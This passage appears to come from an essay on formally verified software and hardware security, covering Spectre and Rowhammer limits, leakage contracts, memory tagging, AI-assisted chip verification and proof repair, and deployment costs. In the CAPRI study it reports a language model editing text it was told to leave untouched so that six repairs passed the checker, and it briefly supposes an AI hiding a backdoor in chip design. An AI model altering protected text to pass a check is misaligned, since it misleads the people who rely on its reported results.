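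The translator would need to know which row each address belongs to. The operating system chooses physical addresses, the memory controller assigns them to rows, and the chip may replace faulty rows with spares. Manufacturers don't generally publish these details. Luo and colleagues had to leave out many chips from one manufacturer because the layout was too hard to reverse-engineer. Secrecy is only a practical obstacle, since a manufacturer could choose to supply this information.

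Choosing T is harder. In the modules that Luo and colleagues tested, the average number of openings per neighbour before the first flip ranged from 9,684 to 44,468, and the weakest rows matter more than the average. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports that, over 100,000 repeated measurements of a single row in each tested module or chip, the threshold changed unpredictably from one measurement to the next. Testing therefore can't establish T with certainty. An engineer could choose a very low value, which would make flips unlikely but wouldn't prove them impossible.

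Omohundro would presumably answer that the physics should determine T. But when Luo and colleagues compared physical models with 96 real chips, the models wrongly predicted that hammering a row from both sides would only turn 1s into 0s. Every chip showed flips in both directions. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* offers better simulations that reproduce both. It finds that the direction depends mainly on where charge traps, places that capture and release electrons, sit in each cell. This is encouraging for the proposal because it shows that physical models can improve. But nobody has a map of the traps in billions of cells, so a proof would have to assume the worst arrangement in every one.

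The rule could also be wrong. A 2014 safety proof based on how often a program opened adjacent rows would not have covered RowPress, which depends on how long a row stays open, or ColumnDisturb, which affects rows far beyond the adjacent ones. The rule also has to count openings by all programs and attached devices together, so translating one program isn't enough, and a Thunderbolt device doesn't run translated code at all.

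For now, the proposal is more promising as a way to add a safety margin to a closed system with well-understood memory than as a proof for the chips people already own.

The table gives the position for existing chips when an attacker can run code on them.

| Attack | Assumption that fails | Software remedy | Can software close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre | code behind a failed check leaves no trace | constant-time code, barriers, clearing shared state, separate machines | in part |
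| Meltdown | page tables stop programs from using kernel data | remove the kernel from each program's address space | in part, but nearly all |
| Rowhammer, RowPress, ColumnDisturb | memory changes only when something writes to it | guard rows, limits on access patterns | in part |
| GhostWrite | every access by a program goes through the page tables | disable the vector extension | fully |
| Halting the C908 or X60 | no ordinary program can stop the processor | disable the vector extension | fully |
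| Halting the C906 | no ordinary program can stop the processor | none | not at all |

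## Whether new generations of chips would be required

If software cannot fully protect an existing chip from attacks like Rowhammer and Spectre, verifying the whole software stack may not be enough. People who raise this objection can mean at least three things:

- **Strong form:** no proof about software makes a computer secure until someone replaces its chips.
- **Weaker form:** owners need new chips only to keep secrets between programs that share one.
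- **Weakest form:** existing chips would do, but new ones would make the proofs cheaper.

Rowhammer is the best argument for the strong form, because it lets an attacker change data as well as read them. But the fault is in the memory, which some computers' owners can replace without replacing the processor. A pump controller that runs only its owner's verified programs also gives an attacker few chances to hammer its memory. The strong form therefore seems too broad, though it may hold for a laptop whose browser regularly runs untrusted code.

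The weaker form has better support, since Spectre affects processors from all the large makers and the software fixes are partial or slow. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, wrote a 2018 paper with Qian Ge and Yuval Yarom titled *No Security Without Time Protection: We Need a New Hardware-Software Contract*. *Relational Models of Microarchitectures for Formal Security Analyses* (2021) also argues that secure software requires contracts that expose the security implications of particular processors. A new contract would not necessarily require new chips, because a manufacturer could in principle write one for chips it has already sold. It would help only if those chips behave predictably enough for programmers to write useful software under it.

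### A contract about timing

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) explains the idea with a small processor whose division instruction takes 32 clock cycles, but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. The instruction set doesn't specify timing, so a programmer who divides by a secret number has no warning that an attacker can learn something about that number.

A leakage contract adds a list of what each instruction may reveal. Write contract(s) for everything on that list when a program runs from starting state s, and timing(s) for what an attacker can observe in each cycle. The manufacturer has to ensure that, for any two starting states s and s′ with the same caches and stored predictions,

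contract(s) = contract(s′) ⟹ timing(s) = timing(s′)

The programmer has to ensure that, for all secrets a and a′ and every public input m,

contract(a, m) = contract(a′, m)

Together these give timing(a, m) = timing(a′, m), so the attacker learns nothing about the secret, and the programmer does not need to know the chip's internal design.

For the small processor, the contract could list the whole divisor or only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, and either would be true of this chip. A program that divides by a secret number between 2 and 9 is secure under the narrower contract but not under the broader one. But the broader contract leaves the manufacturer more freedom. If the next model also had a shortcut for divisors that are powers of two, it would violate the narrower contract and invalidate every security proof that relied on it.

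A contract can cover speculation by also listing what the instructions on a wrongly guessed path reveal, an approach developed in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020). Programmers must add barriers against Spectre if the list includes the addresses those instructions load, but can leave the barriers out if the chip satisfies a contract that omits those addresses. Better chips can't prevent every leak, though. Reineke gives the example of a program that waits one second or a hundred depending on a secret, which leaks the secret on any processor.

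Without a contract, even verified software relies on guesses about the processor. HACL*, a library of verified cryptography, assumes that integer multiplication always takes the same time. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala point out in *Granite* (2026) that the time varies on some ARM and older x86 processors.

Arm and Intel now offer modes that guarantee certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has proposed extensions with a similar guarantee. But Reineke notes that these guarantees do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution, and that stating them precisely as contracts is still an open research problem.

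Outsiders can test a commercial chip against a proposed contract by running a program on two inputs that should look the same under the contract and measuring whether they do. Reineke describes how Revizor, a tool for such tests, led to the discovery of several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. To prove that a chip satisfies a contract, outsiders would need its design, which most manufacturers keep secret. Reineke thinks commercial designs are probably too complex for even the manufacturers to verify with current methods.

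### Processors that come with a proof

Proofs exist for small open-source processors. LeaVe, a tool introduced in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023), has verified timing contracts for three simple RISC-V designs. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) reports verifying a simple processor that executes instructions out of order, as fast commercial chips do, but describes scaling to more complex ones as a continuing challenge. According to Reineke, another tool works on BOOM, a more complex out-of-order design, but only identifies instructions that are safe to use on secrets. Programs restricted to those instructions could not use branches or memory accesses, even on public data.

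These tools check only the processor's timing and assume that its results are correct. Lau and colleagues prove both properties together for a pipelined processor that predicts branches and handles interrupts and external devices.

Interrupts show why an ordinary correctness proof is not enough. The instruction set usually lets a chip choose exactly when, between two instructions, to respond to an interrupt. Suppose a chip responds immediately if a secret bit is 1 and one instruction later if it is 0. Each response is allowed, so the chip refines its instruction set in the sense that seL4's C code refines its specification. It also leaks the bit. Lau and colleagues therefore require a function f such that

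timing(public, secret) = f(public)

where "public" includes everything the contract allows the program to reveal. The designer may choose any f, and so may decide how long instructions take or when interrupts occur, as long as the choice doesn't depend on secrets.

The researchers then combined this result with a proof about an encryption program, Salsa20, to prove in Rocq that running the program on the processor does not leak secrets through cycle-by-cycle timing. The contract does not appear in the final theorem, so nobody has to trust the contract. It corresponds to M in the argument about internal specifications made by Chlipala, who is one of the three researchers.

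The result covers a minimal instruction set, one thread of execution and programs that cannot change their own code. It doesn't cover power use or physical attacks. Lau and colleagues also write that none of the published hardware defences they cite against speculative attacks has a verified implementation.

An earlier MIT project joined even more layers, though without timing. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) modelled an application, its device drivers, a compiler and a RISC-V processor together in Coq and proved that the whole system behaves correctly. A single proof across layers exposes any conflicting assumptions made by the developers of neighbouring layers. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) later verified all the software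 of a small server down to machine language, but not its processor. The server switches one bit on or off when it receives an authenticated message.

These projects show that a proof can run from an application down to a processor design. They provide little evidence about the cost for a processor with many cores and several levels of cache, the kind most people own.

### Keeping programs apart in time

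Many programs handle secrets but cannot avoid revealing something under a contract, for example a database that looks up a customer's record. If such a program shares a chip with strangers, the operating system has to hide its traces. The seL4 group calls this time protection. The kernel does three things:

1. When it switches from Alice's program to Mallory's, it clears the caches and predictions that belong to that core.
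2. It gives each program memory that maps to a different part of the cache the cores share.
3. It starts Mallory's turn at a fixed time, however long the clearing took.

The third step is needed because the time it takes to clear a cache depends on how much changed data must be written back to main memory. Suppose a cache has 512 entries and each changed one takes 10 nanoseconds to write back. Clearing then takes between almost no time and about 5 microseconds, and Mallory could work out how much data Alice changed from when her own turn begins. If the kernel always waits 6 microseconds and switches programs every millisecond, the waiting takes up 0.6 per cent of the processor's time. Refilling the caches and having a smaller share of the common one slow programs further, by an amount that varies between programs.

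This works only if the chip lets the kernel clear or divide everything that affects timing, and limits how long the clearing can take. The kernel can't do anything about an undocumented predictor that keeps its contents through the switch. That is why the group wants a new contract between hardware and software. Programs on different cores also compete for the connection to main memory, which a kernel usually cannot divide between them.

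The kernel can also leak secrets. If it touches an address in Mallory's part of the shared cache while serving Alice, Mallory may detect the access. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) answers the question the group posed in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). Its method records every address the kernel touches and proves a few invariants about those addresses. Despite the paper's title, the result depends on first extending seL4's existing security proof to include this record. The group has already changed the kernel to meet the new requirements.

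### Memory protection in hardware

Chips can also enforce some properties that would otherwise have to be proved about the software. CHERI, an instruction-set extension developed by the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach and a list of permitted operations. The processor marks each valid capability with a hidden bit, which it clears if a program tries to forge or alter one.

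In the message server, `msg` would become a capability for exactly 100 bytes, and the processor would stop the program if it tried to read past the end. This gives C code much of Rust's protection without translating it, although the developer must recompile the code and sometimes adjust it. Like Rust, capabilities do not stop the server from sending Alice's old message to Mallory, and guaranteeing that the server never stops unexpectedly still requires a proof.

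The most obvious drawback is higher memory use. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes 16 bytes instead of 8. A linked-list element with two links and an 8-byte number grows from 24 bytes to 48, including padding, but text and pictures stay the same size. Reineke mentions that researchers have described CHERI in Sail, the language used for the processor model in the xv6 proof, so proofs about CHERI machines would have a model to start from.

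Apple has put a different kind of memory protection, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, into products. The operating system gives each small block of memory a tag, and the processor allows an access only if the pointer carries the same tag. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so a program that runs off the end of one block crashes. The system also changes a block's tag before reusing it, which stops a program from using memory it has already given up.

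Arm's tags have four bits, so a pointer to an unrelated block has roughly a one in 16 chance of carrying the right tag. Tags therefore make attacks unreliable, whereas a proof or a capability rules out the access. Apple doesn't claim that its new protection is perfectly secure, but it reports that its own attackers tried earlier exploits used against its devices and could not make any of them work, even after substituting new bugs.

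A contract about timing also matters for memory tagging. Apple designed its chips so that a tag's value can't affect speculative execution. Google's Pixel phones lack this property, and researchers have shown that attackers can bypass their tagging as a result. A specification that covers only which memory accesses succeed would not distinguish the two designs.

Apple accepted some leakage through the simplest variant of Spectre because it considered the general remedy far too slow. It limited the leak so that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to exploit a bug reliably. Finding that many would take a person a lot of work, but it might be much easier for an AI that can search a whole operating system.

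Apple offers the full protection only on devices with an A19, M5 or later processor. Older iPhones receive the improvements to memory allocation, but a software update cannot add the tag checks.

### What AI does in chip design

Engineers describe a chip at the register-transfer level, usually in Verilog or a related language, specifying how its stored values change at each clock tick. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can patch the wiring of a finished chip, so engineers spend years testing and refining a design before manufacture, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia taps Vera chips to build next-generation chips* (2026). Siemens, which sells emulation equipment, says Arm checked a new data-centre processor by emulating a model of more than 10 billion gates.

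Chipmakers have long used formal tools on parts of their designs, and AI companies now want to extend this. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic adapted its mathematical system Aristotle to Verilog and C in October 2026. Harmonic's *Aristotle* explains that a conventional compiler translates the design into Lean. The AI turns a requirement in English into a theorem and searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step. The engineer receives a proof with its assumptions, a counterexample to run on the design, or a notice that Aristotle could neither prove nor disprove the requirement.

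Harmonic advertises that Aristotle found bugs 110,000 clock cycles deep in the hardest part of a design by the chip company Tensordyne. If a counter overflowed after 110,000 cycles, for example, a bounded model checker with a limit of 1,000 cycles would never reach the overflow, and a simulation would reach it only with the right inputs. A proof by invariant has no cycle limit. It would fail at the step from the counter's highest value to the next, however long the chip would take to get there.

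Inc. Russia lists Nvidia among the chipmakers testing Aristotle, but Nvidia's venture arm has also invested in Harmonic. Customer quotations on a sales page are also weak evidence. Users have to trust the compiler that produces the Lean version, which is a risk because such translators can have faults, as Ebner's eight-bit registers showed.

Others are automating the surrounding work. *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) translates existing chip designs into Lean and generates theorems to match their structure, which previously took a lot of manual effort. Nvidia describes an agent that writes Verilog, tests it and uses the errors to revise it. Normal Computing's *Building an open source Verilog simulator with AI* describes writing 580,000 lines in 43 days, with more of the changes devoted to formal verification than to any other part. By comparison, newer processors alone made Cadence's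 formal tool Jasper up to 1.5 times faster in Nvidia's tests (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

All of this concerns tools and parts of chips. But Reineke attributes the limits of current contract proofs to methods that don't scale and annotations that people must write by hand, and the agents in the xv6 project were good at producing large numbers of invariants. AI could plausibly extend proofs to much larger processors. For a chip already in use, an attempted proof may well produce a counterexample, and the owner would then know for certain that the chip needs a workaround or a replacement.

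### From a design to a replaced machine

Apple's dates give an idea of how long a new hardware protection takes at present:

- In 2018, Apple shipped an earlier protection for pointers and immediately began work on the next one.
- In 2019, Arm published its first specification for memory tags, in which Apple found serious weaknesses.
- In 2022, Arm published an improved specification.
- In 2025, the first iPhones with the new protection went on sale.

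Apple describes this as five years of design and engineering. Its team of attackers worked on the project from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototypes. AI could speed up the specification, the design, the simulated attacks and any proofs. It can do much less to shorten manufacturing, physical tests on samples, or the years owners keep their existing machines.

The table shows how much this matters. The five years for design come from Apple's account, although they include some prototype work. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

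| Stage | At today's pace | If AI does most of the design and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Design, proof and simulated attacks | 5 years | 1 year |
| Manufacture, tests and one corrected version | 1 year | 1 year |
| Replacement of all machines, a fifth each year | 5 years | 5 years |
| Total | 11 years | 7 years |

Even if design took no time, the total would still be six years, though half of the machines in the right-hand column would have new chips after four and a half. For industrial equipment that stays in service for 20 years, the totals would be 26 and 22 years, so faster design hardly helps. A proof could save some time in the factory stage by catching errors that would otherwise require a corrected version.

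Some owners could avoid having new chips manufactured by loading a formally verified processor design onto a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. A processor implemented this way is much slower than an ordinary one, so this suits a controller or a device that protects cryptographic keys better than a web server.

### Getting by with the chips that exist

A defender who can't wait for new chips could move the most sensitive work to simple ones. A processor that never speculates is not vulnerable to Spectre, and researchers can already verify small processors. A company could keep its signing keys on such a chip and have the main server send it documents to sign. An attacker who controlled the server could still request signatures but could not steal the keys. Like the helicopter's proved core, this approach does little for a large database, which needs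 a fast processor to search its records.

Replacing data-centre machines first also makes sense. Cloud companies run many strangers' programs on the same chip, where leaks between programs do the most harm, and each company can replace thousands of machines at once. The computers that are slowest to replace, such as those in power stations, mostly run only their owner's software. An attacker has to break into them before using most chip attacks, so verified software helps protect them even on old processors.

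The remaining option is to tolerate a slow leak. At one bit per second, an attacker would need just over four minutes to copy a 256-bit encryption key, but over 250 years to copy a gigabyte of records. Such a leak could be tolerable in a system that changes its keys every minute, but not in one that keeps the same key for years, especially if that key unlocks the records. An attacker may find a way to speed up the leak, so anyone who relies on this argument needs a proved upper limit on the rate, which again requires a contract.

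New chips would have limits too, because a proof about a chip's design does not cover the manufactured chip. If an AI hid a back door in the Verilog, the proof should fail wherever the back door violated the specification. But a factory worker could add a few transistors afterwards, or a supplier could swap the chip during delivery, and compromise the machine without invalidating the proof. Ordinary manufacturing defects and wear can also make a correctly designed chip misbehave. Buyers can open sample chips and examine them under a microscope, but this usually destroys them, so the chips that are installed have not been inspected this way.

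## Putting verified software into use and keeping it verified

A proof protects only the machines that run the proved code. When a team finishes a verified encryption library, servers still run the old one, and attackers can keep exploiting its flaws until each owner installs the replacement. The proof also covers only one version of the program, so after each new feature or repair, the guarantee is lost unless somebody proves the program again.

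### How HACL* got into Firefox

The verified cryptography library HACL* came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. In September 2017 Mozilla (2017) announced that HACL*'s code for Curve25519, a method of agreeing on encryption keys, was in the test version of Firefox and should reach ordinary users in November. Mozilla called it almost 20 per cent faster than the old code, though its figures of 19,500 operations a second against 15,100 give an increase of 29 per cent.

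*Shipping (some) HACL*, an engineer's account of the work, lists what Mozilla required before code could enter NSS, Firefox's cryptography library. The code had to be correct, which is the only one of the requirements that a proof meets. It also had to be no slower than the code it replaced. People had to be able to read, review and modify it. It had to run on every platform that NSS supports, or come with a fallback. Updates had to flow easily in both directions, and the verification tools had to run inside Mozilla's build system.

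Readability caused the most trouble. The researchers wrote HACL* in F*, a language for programs with proofs, and used a tool to translate it into C. Mozilla's engineers found the first C versions hard to read, so the researchers improved the translator. The C still contains oddities such as `(uint32_t)4U`, which converts a number to the type it already has, and reviewers accept things in it that they would reject in handwritten code. Tidying it by hand would probably void the proof, as the Mozilla developer jcj warned in *[meta] Integrate verified cryptographic primitives into NSS*, so Mozilla changes only the formatting. Whenever someone submits a change to NSS, the build system proves the HACL* source again and compares the generated C with the copy in NSS.

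### miTLS and Amazon's authorisation engine

Project Everest also worked on miTLS, an implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Few people use miTLS, while OpenSSL, which has not been verified, remains popular. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites the interface as a reason, since miTLS provides different functions from OpenSSL's and developers would have to rewrite their programs to switch.

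That account also describes miTLS as formally verified, which is only partly true of the version meant for deployment. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective on the project, reports that the team proved the record layer, which encrypts data once a connection exists. The team never finished the machine-checked proof of the handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys, partly because its priorities shifted. Adopting miTLS would therefore have meant rewriting applications for a library whose most delicate part lacked the proof. A later project, Bert13, completed such a proof for a Rust implementation of TLS 1.3.

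Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoided most of these difficulties because it built a verified component for itself. The component is an engine that decides whether to allow requests for a customer's data by checking them against the customer's rules, more than a billion times a second. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), AWS decided in 2019 that its existing engine needed more assurance and put the verified replacement into service in early 2024. The team wrote it in Dafny, another language for programs with proofs, and translated it into readable Java so that engineers who don't know Dafny could review and debug it.

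| | HACL* in Firefox | miTLS | AWS authorisation engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | replaces single routines inside NSS | other programs need rewriting | gives the same answers as the old engine |
| Speed | at least as fast as the old code | fast record layer | three times faster |
| Code that engineers see | generated C, after improvements | generated C | generated Java |
| Who maintains it | the researchers, with a copy at Mozilla | a research team that moved on | AWS |

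Speed doesn't explain the difference well, since miTLS had fast parts too. The interface and the maintainer probably mattered more, though three cases can't settle which factor matters most. Ahman and colleagues conclude that components an owner can adopt one at a time succeed, while large replacements take too much work to integrate. Their parser generator, EverParse, supports this conclusion. Since 2021 its code has checked the headers of every message passing through the virtual network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers built it with the Windows networking engineers, and nobody had to replace the rest of the network software.

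They also found that readable code sometimes persuaded owners more than a small trusted computing base did. Mozilla and AWS both deploy translated code that their engineers can read, although this means they must also trust the translator.

### How a proof breaks

Suppose a maintainer of the message server rewrites its copying loop to run backwards:

```c
uint32_t i = len;
while (i > 0) {
    i--;
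    out[i] = msg[start + i];
}
```

The new loop copies the same bytes and meets the same specification, but the old proof fails. Its invariant was that out[k] = msg[start + k] for every k < i. Now i starts at `len`, so the invariant claims that the server has copied everything before it has copied anything. The repaired invariant is

i ≤ len, and out[k] = msg[start + k] for every k with i ≤ k < len

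The invariant needs the new clause i ≤ len because the new loop condition, i > 0, does not keep the writes inside `out` as the old condition, i < len, did. An agent should find this repair quickly, but in a large program hundreds of other lemmas may depend on the changed invariant.

A new version of the prover can break a proof even if nobody changes the program. SMT solvers search by rules of thumb and stop at a time limit, so a version that searches in a different order may not finish in time. The National Academies note that renaming a variable or reordering definitions can have the same effect. Lean proofs also depend on versions. *Lean Refactor* (2026) had to leave research-level projects out of a test across versions because they compile only with the versions of Lean and its mathematics library they were built for. The software's owner can avoid the problem by never updating the prover,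 but then won't get fixes for soundness bugs.

A new compiler is more dangerous, because a proof about source code may still pass. If the proof assumes that signed integers wrap around on overflow, a compiler update could remove the overflow check from the signed version of `allowed`, and the proof checker would give no warning. Proofs about compiled code fail when the compiler's output changes, as the xv6 proofs did, so the owner at least learns of the change.

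Before AI, large projects needed permanent staff to keep their software verified. In Project Everest, at least one person worked full-time on the build system for several years. The project has about 1.3 million lines of F*, and a complete build sends about 66,000 queries to a solver and takes two hours or more.

### What agents can repair

AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language that supports proof. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026), AdaCore's chief product officer, describes memory-copying routines that he had proved seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days. An AI agent did it in about an hour with a few hints, then reworked the proof so that the prover's time limit could be cut from 600 seconds to 120. This was a favourable case, since Ochem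 knew the code was correct and had already written much of the reasoning into it.

Shengyi Wang (2026), in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, had a harder problem, because a new feature had made the old invariant false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a routine that finds memory a program no longer needs and frees it. To save time, it often examines only recently created objects. This was safe as long as no old object pointed to a young one, because the collector could then find every young object still in use without looking at the old ones. The new version lets programs change old objects, so such pointers can appear. The program now records them in a list, which the collector also follows. The invariant changed as follows:

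- old: no pointer leads from an old object to a young one
- new: every pointer from an old object to a young one is on the list

OpenAI's Codex proposed the new invariant, and Wang judged it the right one. Codex then worked for 59.3 hours over twelve days, with 415 human prompts, or about one every nine minutes. It also built on more than a year of human preparation.

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained an assumption from the original proof that the old invariant held. As a result, the guarantee excluded the programs the new feature was for. Wang removed the assumption, which no error message would have revealed.

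Controlled tests give success rates, though on smaller problems. Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *VerusWeave*, deleted parts of the proofs of concurrent Rust programs and gave coding agents 20 minutes to restore them. Four agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna, filled 75 to 85 per cent of 75 single gaps. When the researchers deleted all the selected proofs in a module at once, the agents fully repaired 29 to 47 per cent of 17 modules.

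Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one, but their results don't require that explanation. A module had about four gaps on average, and an agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of closing each gap would close all four 41 per cent of the time. The agents also had the same 20 minutes for a whole module as for a single gap. A more serious limitation is that the code was correct and the missing proof was known to exist. After a real change, the code, the specification or the old invariant may be wrong.

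In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to repair twelve proofs that had failed during development in Isabelle. The model produced valid repairs in 138 of 180 runs (77 per cent). Isabelle also accepted six other attempts in which the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone. All six came from setups that let the model edit the whole file. Letting it edit only the body of the proof prevented such changes and reduced the number of valid repairs only slightly, from 31 to 29 out of 36.

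This restriction works only if the theorem should stay the same. After a change like Wang's, somebody also has to edit the specification, and the proof can gradually stop establishing what its owner wanted. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes how developers used ChatGPT to work on a proof about a two-tank water system. The proof grew to 16 files, all of which Isabelle accepted without unproved assumptions, but it no longer fully matched the original task.

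Checking proofs is easier to automate than reviewing theorems. A build system can automatically recheck every proof after each change. But a changed definition can change what a theorem states without changing its text, so a reviewer comparing versions may see no reason to reread it. *ProofPatch* (2026) offers a tool meant to keep earlier reviews valid as a Lean project changes.

Agents can also repair a program and its proof together. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses tests to find faults in a verified compiler, fixes them, and updates the correctness proof to match. For owners who change their software every week, this matters more than restoring deleted proofs. AI has already made routine upkeep much cheaper, so owners who avoided proofs because every release would break them now have less reason to avoid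 them.

### Medical devices, utilities and old controllers

Some owners can't install new software quickly even if it is free and correct. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions American rules on updating medical devices, fear of lawsuits, and equipment that has to work with other vendors' products. It also says that some operators would rather be hacked continuously than stop their systems for a patch. The post cites no particular regulation, so it is hard to say how long an update would have to wait.

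An infusion pump delivers drugs to a patient at a set rate. If its maker replaces the code that reads network messages with a version proved to prevent any message from corrupting the pump's memory, a regulator will also want to know whether the pump still delivers the right dose. The maker may have to repeat tests on real pumps, and AI can't make a 48-hour infusion test finish sooner. AI could help by proving that the old and new code treat every valid message identically, which would be a good argument for accepting the old test results, though the regulator would still have to agree.

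If a water plant stops its controllers for maintenance once a year, an update that arrives at a random time waits six months on average. Some old controllers have no surviving source code or no manufacturer willing to issue an update, so their owners may have to replace them. That involves purchases, electricians and another shutdown, much like replacing chips.

Strict sectors can nevertheless accept verified software when its developers plan for it from the start. The National Academies describe iFACTS, a British air traffic control system with 250,000 lines of SPARK code and proofs of properties including the absence of run-time errors. Work began in 2006, the system entered service in 2011, and controllers still use it. The obstacle for these sectors seems to be changing installed systems rather than an objection to proof.

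AI can ease the programming obstacles. It can give a verified library OpenSSL's interface, adapt generated code to a company's style, port it to an unusual platform, and find faster versions that still satisfy the proof. These were serious problems for the HACL* and miTLS teams. AI can also prepare documents for a regulator and rehearse an update on a simulated plant. It helps much less with waiting for a shutdown, physical tests, and an operator's reluctance to touch a system that works.

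### Who pays for shared software

AWS paid for its proof and kept the benefit, but when a volunteer spends time verifying an open-source library, the benefit goes to everyone who uses it. Suppose that each year, keeping a library verified costs $200,000 and saves 1,000 companies $1,000 each. The total saving is $1 million, but no company would gain by paying the full cost alone, so each may wait for another to pay.

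If AI cut the cost of the proof to $500, any one of the companies could pay the whole bill and still come out ahead. Each might still wait for another to pay, but the maintainer would no longer need to organise hundreds of contributors. The human attention required is harder to reduce, because someone the users trust has to decide whether to accept a proof written by strangers, read its theorem, and answer questions about it for years.

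Even Firefox had trouble keeping its verified code up to date. HACL* gained support for IBM's PowerPC processors, and an IBM engineer asked on Mozilla's tracking page when NSS would include it. A Mozilla developer replied that an update was planned for the following month. The engineer later asked again, pointing out that the file was 16 months old and still lacked PowerPC support. The page shows no answer, and Mozilla lowered the priority of the task. IBM wanted the update, but Mozilla controlled the copy and may have had little use for PowerPC. An AI agent could probably have prepared the update in a day, but it would still have needed someone at Mozilla who wanted to include it.

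### While old and new software run side by side

An attacker can use a new AI model on the day it becomes available. Suppose attackers and defenders both need a week to find a flaw in a widely used parser, and the defenders need another week to prove a replacement. A browser that updates itself is exposed for a week or two. A water plant that must wait for a regulator's approval and a shutdown before installing the replacement is exposed for about six months, even if its defenders are just as skilled. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* repeats a rumour from the vulnerability trade that when one team finds a new flaw, a dozen others using the same models find it within a day or two. The rumour is third-hand but plausible, and if it is true, defenders can't count on a flaw staying unknown while they prepare.

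Attackers will also go around the proved parts. Roughly,

cost of breaking in = the smallest of: cost through the parser, cost through a stolen password, cost through unproved code

If an attacker can break in through a parser flaw for $1,000 or with a stolen password for $3,000, proving the parser correct raises the cost of breaking in to only $3,000. AI may then lower that cost by writing messages that trick employees into revealing their passwords. A service with correct cryptography can also be insecure because it manages its keys badly. A company that spends its whole security budget on proofs may therefore be no harder to break into. The proof is still worth having, especially where one parser flaw would let an attacker into thousands of machines but passwords have to be stolen one by one.

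There is also a good case for optimism. According to the post, the cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to help defenders much more than attackers. The post's author thinks this may eventually come true but is clearly wrong for now. Much of the most exposed software belongs to a few companies that can update it quickly. In 2017, Mozilla expected to take only about two months to go from the first test version with verified Curve25519 to a release for all users. Cloud companies can replace a component on thousands of machines without asking their customers to do anything.

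Defenders can also gain a lot without replacing everything. Google's Android team moved new development to memory-safe languages, mostly leaving old code in place and fixing its bugs as people found them. Over six years, memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities, according to the National Academies. Android used safer languages rather than proofs, but its results suggest that a partial change can remove most of one kind of flaw. Six years may be too long against attackers with capable AI, though agents can now rewrite programs much faster than Android's developers could.

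Chlipala is relatively optimistic for a similar reason. In his reply to the post, he argues that an AI able to destroy companies through their software should also be able to develop better software automatically. He worries that defenders in a hurry will patch old programs instead of replacing the methods that produced them. He is probably right about what AI will be able to write. That may be enough for a browser or a cloud service, because the owner can install the new software within weeks. A hospital with 500 infusion pumps would still need an approved version from the manufacturer and someone to take each pump out of use while it is updated.

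## What it would cost, and whether only AI could do it

A proof is worth paying for if it prevents more loss than it costs:

cost of proof and upkeep < expected loss without the proof − expected loss with it

The owner should estimate the loss "without the proof" assuming that the next best defences are in place. Suppose a company expects to lose $2 million a year through flaws in one server, and a proof costing $400,000 a year would prevent 90 per cent of that. With no other defences, the proof would be well worth buying. But a search for bugs and a rewrite in Rust might together cost $100,000 a year and prevent 80 per cent of the loss. That would leave $400,000 of expected loss, of which the proof could prevent $360,000, less than it costs. If AI made attacks five times as frequent, the same proof would prevent $1.8 million of loss a year and be well worth buying even with the other defences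 in place.

In *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world*, Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) add up the costs of major software failures over 40 years and argue that they justify work on formal verification. Such totals are a good argument for research, but a system's owner can't use them to decide whether to buy a particular proof, because a cheaper method might have prevented many of the same failures.

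### How the work grows with the length of a program

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* published an estimate of the cost of large proofs in April 2026. It combines three findings from earlier research:

1. Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof.
2. The length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.
3. The length of a specification grows roughly in proportion to the length of the code.

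Twice as much code therefore means a specification twice as long, a proof four times as long and four times the effort. If a reference project with L lines of code took P person-years, a program with n lines takes

E = P(n/L)²

The article uses seL4 as its reference, rounded to 10,000 lines of code and 20 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many. Assuming effort grows with the square of code size, its proof would take 16 million times the effort, or 320 million person-years. It would take 80,000 person-years if effort grew only in proportion to code size.

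The article also asks how much code a very large project could verify. For the budget it takes 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into writing the Linux kernel. If AI makes the work s times faster, the square law gives

n = L√(7,500s/P)

| AI speed-up | Lines under the square law | Lines under proportional growth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 194,000 | 3.75 million |
| 10-fold | 612,000 | 37.5 million |
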